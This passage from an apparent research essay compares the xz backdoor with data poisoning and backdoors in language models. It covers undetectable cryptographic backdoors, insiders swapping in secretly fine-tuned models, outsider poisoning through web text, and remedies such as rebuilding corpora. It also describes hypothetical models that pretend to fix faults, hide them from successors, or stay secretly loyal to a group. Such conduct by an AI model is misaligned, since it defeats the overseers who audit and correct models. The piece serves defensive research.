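Even with the proof, the defender still has to get the labelled examples. In another test, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the model itself. This worked well for up to eight strings, though with three or more it needed more examples than the attacker had used. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A long secret phrase can therefore stay secret for a long time. But poisoned documents usually contain the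 phrase, so an investigator who finds them can read it.

The proof covers attacks in which the secret reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. It does not cover training text that the attacker has optimised against a secret key, or a model that consults an outside service to check a signature. Hu and colleagues' documents, which state the link between trigger and payload in prose, also fall outside its exact setting, but anyone who read them would learn the rule.

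Researchers have built cryptographically protected backdoors by other means. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key for altering any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the program approves it.

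One of the two methods in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a check for a digital signature to a finished classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several working triggers cannot make a new one, so this method comes closest to the role of the private key in xz. The guarantee does not extend to people who can inspect the parameters.

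The other method's backdoor stays hidden even when someone inspects the parameters and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the model's starting state. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained without tampering. The method applies to a few simple kinds of classifier, not to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues considered data poisoning as an alternative and thought it would probably be detectable.

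Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deeper networks whose first layer is fixed random numbers. The trainer again changes only those numbers, and in large enough networks even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal the change. Anyone who knows the secret can alter any input considerably while barely affecting the output. The paper also shows that in one of the 2022 designs, people without the key could produce stronger manipulations than the key holder, so a backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no special power.

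All of these designs require control over the training program or the finished model, so an insider who can only add documents cannot use them. To build a backdoor that only they could trigger, as in xz, an insider would need to work on the training code. An audit of the data would then find nothing, because the data would be clean.

### How a hidden backdoor shows itself

The xz backdoor added code that made the library larger and took time to run, and Freund noticed the delay. Magill emphasises how much the discovery depended on Freund, since someone else might have reported that the new version was a little slow, and perhaps nobody would have followed it up.

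Poisoning does not make a model larger or slower, because training changes the values of its parameters but not their number. Hu and colleagues found that a poisoned model's benchmark scores also look the same as a clean one's. And people who use a model over the internet cannot profile it the way Freund profiled software on his own machine.

Unlike the xz backdoor, a poisoned model misbehaves visibly for anyone who triggers it, even by accident. The xz backdoor responded only to the key holder, so no one else could have discovered its purpose by triggering it accidentally. A coding agent with a backdoor triggered by a common kind of file path may misbehave while a developer is keeping logs. For this reason, Banerjee doubts that a backdoor triggered by all American code would survive testing before release. An attacker can choose a rarer trigger, but will then reach fewer victims.

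The xz backdoor was discovered because it slowed SSH logins, but a backdoor in a poisoned model causes no comparable slowdown. Developers who rely on someone noticing an oddity would therefore depend on the backdoor activating on an input the attacker did not intend.

### Taking a backdoor out again

Debian returned to an older version of xz the day before the public disclosure. The repair was quick because everyone could identify a clean earlier version and because removing the malicious files removed the whole backdoor. Magill recalls that people still rebuilt many servers because they had to assume the servers were compromised.

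An AI company can also go back to its previous model within a day. That helps only if the previous model is clean, but successive models often share training data. To be confident that a new model is clean, the company would have to find the poisoned documents, remove them and repeat the training from the stage where they entered. This would be a small part of the work if they were in a post-training dataset, but nearly all of it if they were in the pretraining corpus.

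Training the existing model against the payload, as Souly and colleagues did with their language-switching backdoor, takes less compute than training a new one, but it works only against a known payload. A company that has found one trigger cannot be sure there are no others, and it has no equivalent of Collin's commit-by-commit review.

Repairing a backdoored coding assistant would not remove the flaws it had already written into customers' programs. If the assistant had been in use for months, its customers would also have to find those flaws.

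### Outsiders do not need an insider

One objection to the whole comparison is that an attacker doesn't need to become a trusted insider, as Jia Tan did. Anyone can publish text on the web, and the public text that apparently gave Grok 4 its trigger reached the model without help from inside xAI.

Outsiders may also reach the later stages of training. Developers of agents collect training examples by letting a model carry out tasks and recording what it does. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who plants material in the environment where the model works, such as a website it visits. The next version of the model is trained on the recordings and learns the behaviour the attacker wanted, although the attacker never accessed the developer's systems.

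This objection is strong for attacks that need few documents and can work from anywhere in a pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider could place 250 documents through web comments. The objection is weaker for attacks that need far more documents, such as Hu and colleagues' most successful backdoor. Banerjee adds that outsiders cannot control whether their text survives filtering or gets selected, and that when text enters early, later training has more chances to remove its effect.

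Data poisoning therefore doesn't require an insider, but an insider can be certain that the poisoned data gets into training, add more of it, and choose the stage of training at which to add it. A developer who guards only against strangers on the web, or only against employees, is still vulnerable to the other group.

### Insiders have easier routes

An insider may also have an easier option than poisoning training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that replacing a deployed model with a secretly altered one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The insider would fine-tune a copy of the model in private, where nobody audits it, and then replace the original with it. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent this. Banerjee raises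 the same attack and points out that it avoids every data-level defence.

Someone who works on deployment might simply change the written instructions a model receives. An engineer with access to the training program could alter the program or the random numbers it uses.

The objection holds for an insider who wants one quick effect, because these routes look better than poisoning a corpus. For a patient attacker, they have two disadvantages. First, some simple checks would expose them. A company that regularly compares the deployed model's hash with the approved one, as Banerjee recommends, would notice a replacement at once. Second, the replacement lasts only until the next release, when the insider has to act again.

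When training data is poisoned, the company itself trains, tests, signs and deploys the model through its official process, so the hash matches. The xz backdoor spread in a similar way, through a genuine release with a genuine signature. Replacing a finished model is closer to the Codecov attack, in which someone replaced the file that users downloaded with a malicious one.

As companies protect their finished models, insiders will have more reason to tamper with the training data instead. Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to cases where companies prevent model replacement and audit their models but do not track their training data. It would give 40% to cases where companies do all three. The other 5% would go to cases where they only audit, because machine-learning research cannot fix a lack of ordinary security.

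### Thompson's compiler and models that teach models

In his Turing Award lecture, Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a backdoor can survive after every trace of it has gone from the source code. He used the C compiler, the program that turns C code into machine code and is itself written in C. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
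2. The attacker adds another change, so that when the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source code.

Once a compiler carries the backdoor, it passes it on to later versions built from clean source code, so someone who reads all of the source will find nothing. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more than inspecting it.

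Language models now write training data for other language models, so a similar loop is possible. LessWrong posts, including *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* and *Is a self iterating AGI vulnerable to Thompson style trojans*, apply Thompson's idea to AI. In the second post, a model that helps prepare its successor's training only pretends to correct a fault, and arranges for later models to hide it too. Forethought describes an insider who makes one model secretly loyal to a person or group. That model then tampers with the development of later ones so they share its loyalty. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

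On present evidence, the loop is weaker in models than in compilers. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly each time, whereas a model passes on its behavior through training examples, and the effect can fade. Subliminal learning needed a shared base model, and Phantom Transfer needed a large share of the dataset. Neither Forethought nor Banerjee reports an experiment in which a backdoor survived several generations of models.

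Magill suggests another link through Thompson, who said he could have attacked any program that handles other programs. An AI coding assistant is such a program. Unlike a backdoored compiler, which puts its flaw in machine code, a backdoored assistant puts it in source code, where a reviewer at least has a chance to see it.

Thompson's backdoor was real, and colleagues eventually found it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because the hidden code handled a piece of text incorrectly. Like the xz attackers, Thompson made a small programming mistake with a measurable effect. His colleagues rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, which kept the backdoor out of new versions because they no longer relied on the compromised program.

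An AI developer could break a chain of models in the same way, by training on text that no earlier model wrote or influenced. This becomes harder as synthetic text spreads.

### Which software remedies carry over

Requiring a second person to approve each change works best for small post-training datasets and for changes to filtering code, which are short and readable. It does little to protect a pretraining corpus.

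The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the whole training run, which would be extremely expensive, and a faithful repetition on the same poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a trainer could prove that a computation followed the agreed steps. These methods cost considerably more than the training itself, and the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used. It would not show whether the data had been poisoned.

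Rebuilding the corpus is more promising. An independent team could regenerate the finished files from the recorded raw sources and filtering code, then compare their hashes with those of the files that training loaded. This is the data version of Malka's comparison between the tarball and the repository. It would expose documents that an insider had added after filtering, at a small fraction of the cost of training, but it would miss poison in the raw sources. It also works poorly for synthetic text, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For that text, the team would have to keep the original output and a secure record of how each model produced it.

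A signature on a dataset proves who approved it. Qin and colleagues' signing system does not cover an insider who uses a valid key to publish malicious code, and dataset signatures have the same limit. Lins and colleagues favour public logs of every published file, so that the owner of a stolen key can see its misuse. For datasets, a version log that nobody can edit would have a different benefit, since an insider could not quietly remove the poisoned version after training.

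The training-data counterpart to a ban on unexplained binaries is a rule that no document enters a corpus without the kind of recorded origin that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Software could then check each web page's address and crawl date against Common Crawl's copy. This check would catch an insider who invented a web page, but not one who first published the page and waited for the crawler to collect it.

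| Software remedy | Would it have stopped xz? | Counterpart for training data | Would it stop an insider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Probably not | Another person approves each change to a dataset or filter | Sometimes, for small datasets and filtering code; rarely for a pretraining corpus |
| Reproducible build | Only by comparing builds from the tarball and the repository | An independent team rebuilds the corpus and compares it with the files that training loaded | Yes, if the insider added documents after filtering; no, if the raw sources contain the poison |
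| Signed release | No, because Jia Tan could sign | Signed datasets and a permanent log of versions | No, but the log preserves evidence |
| No unexplained binaries | Probably, if enforced | Every document has an origin that software can check | Often, for invented web documents; no, for poison that is already public or comes from a dishonest supplier |
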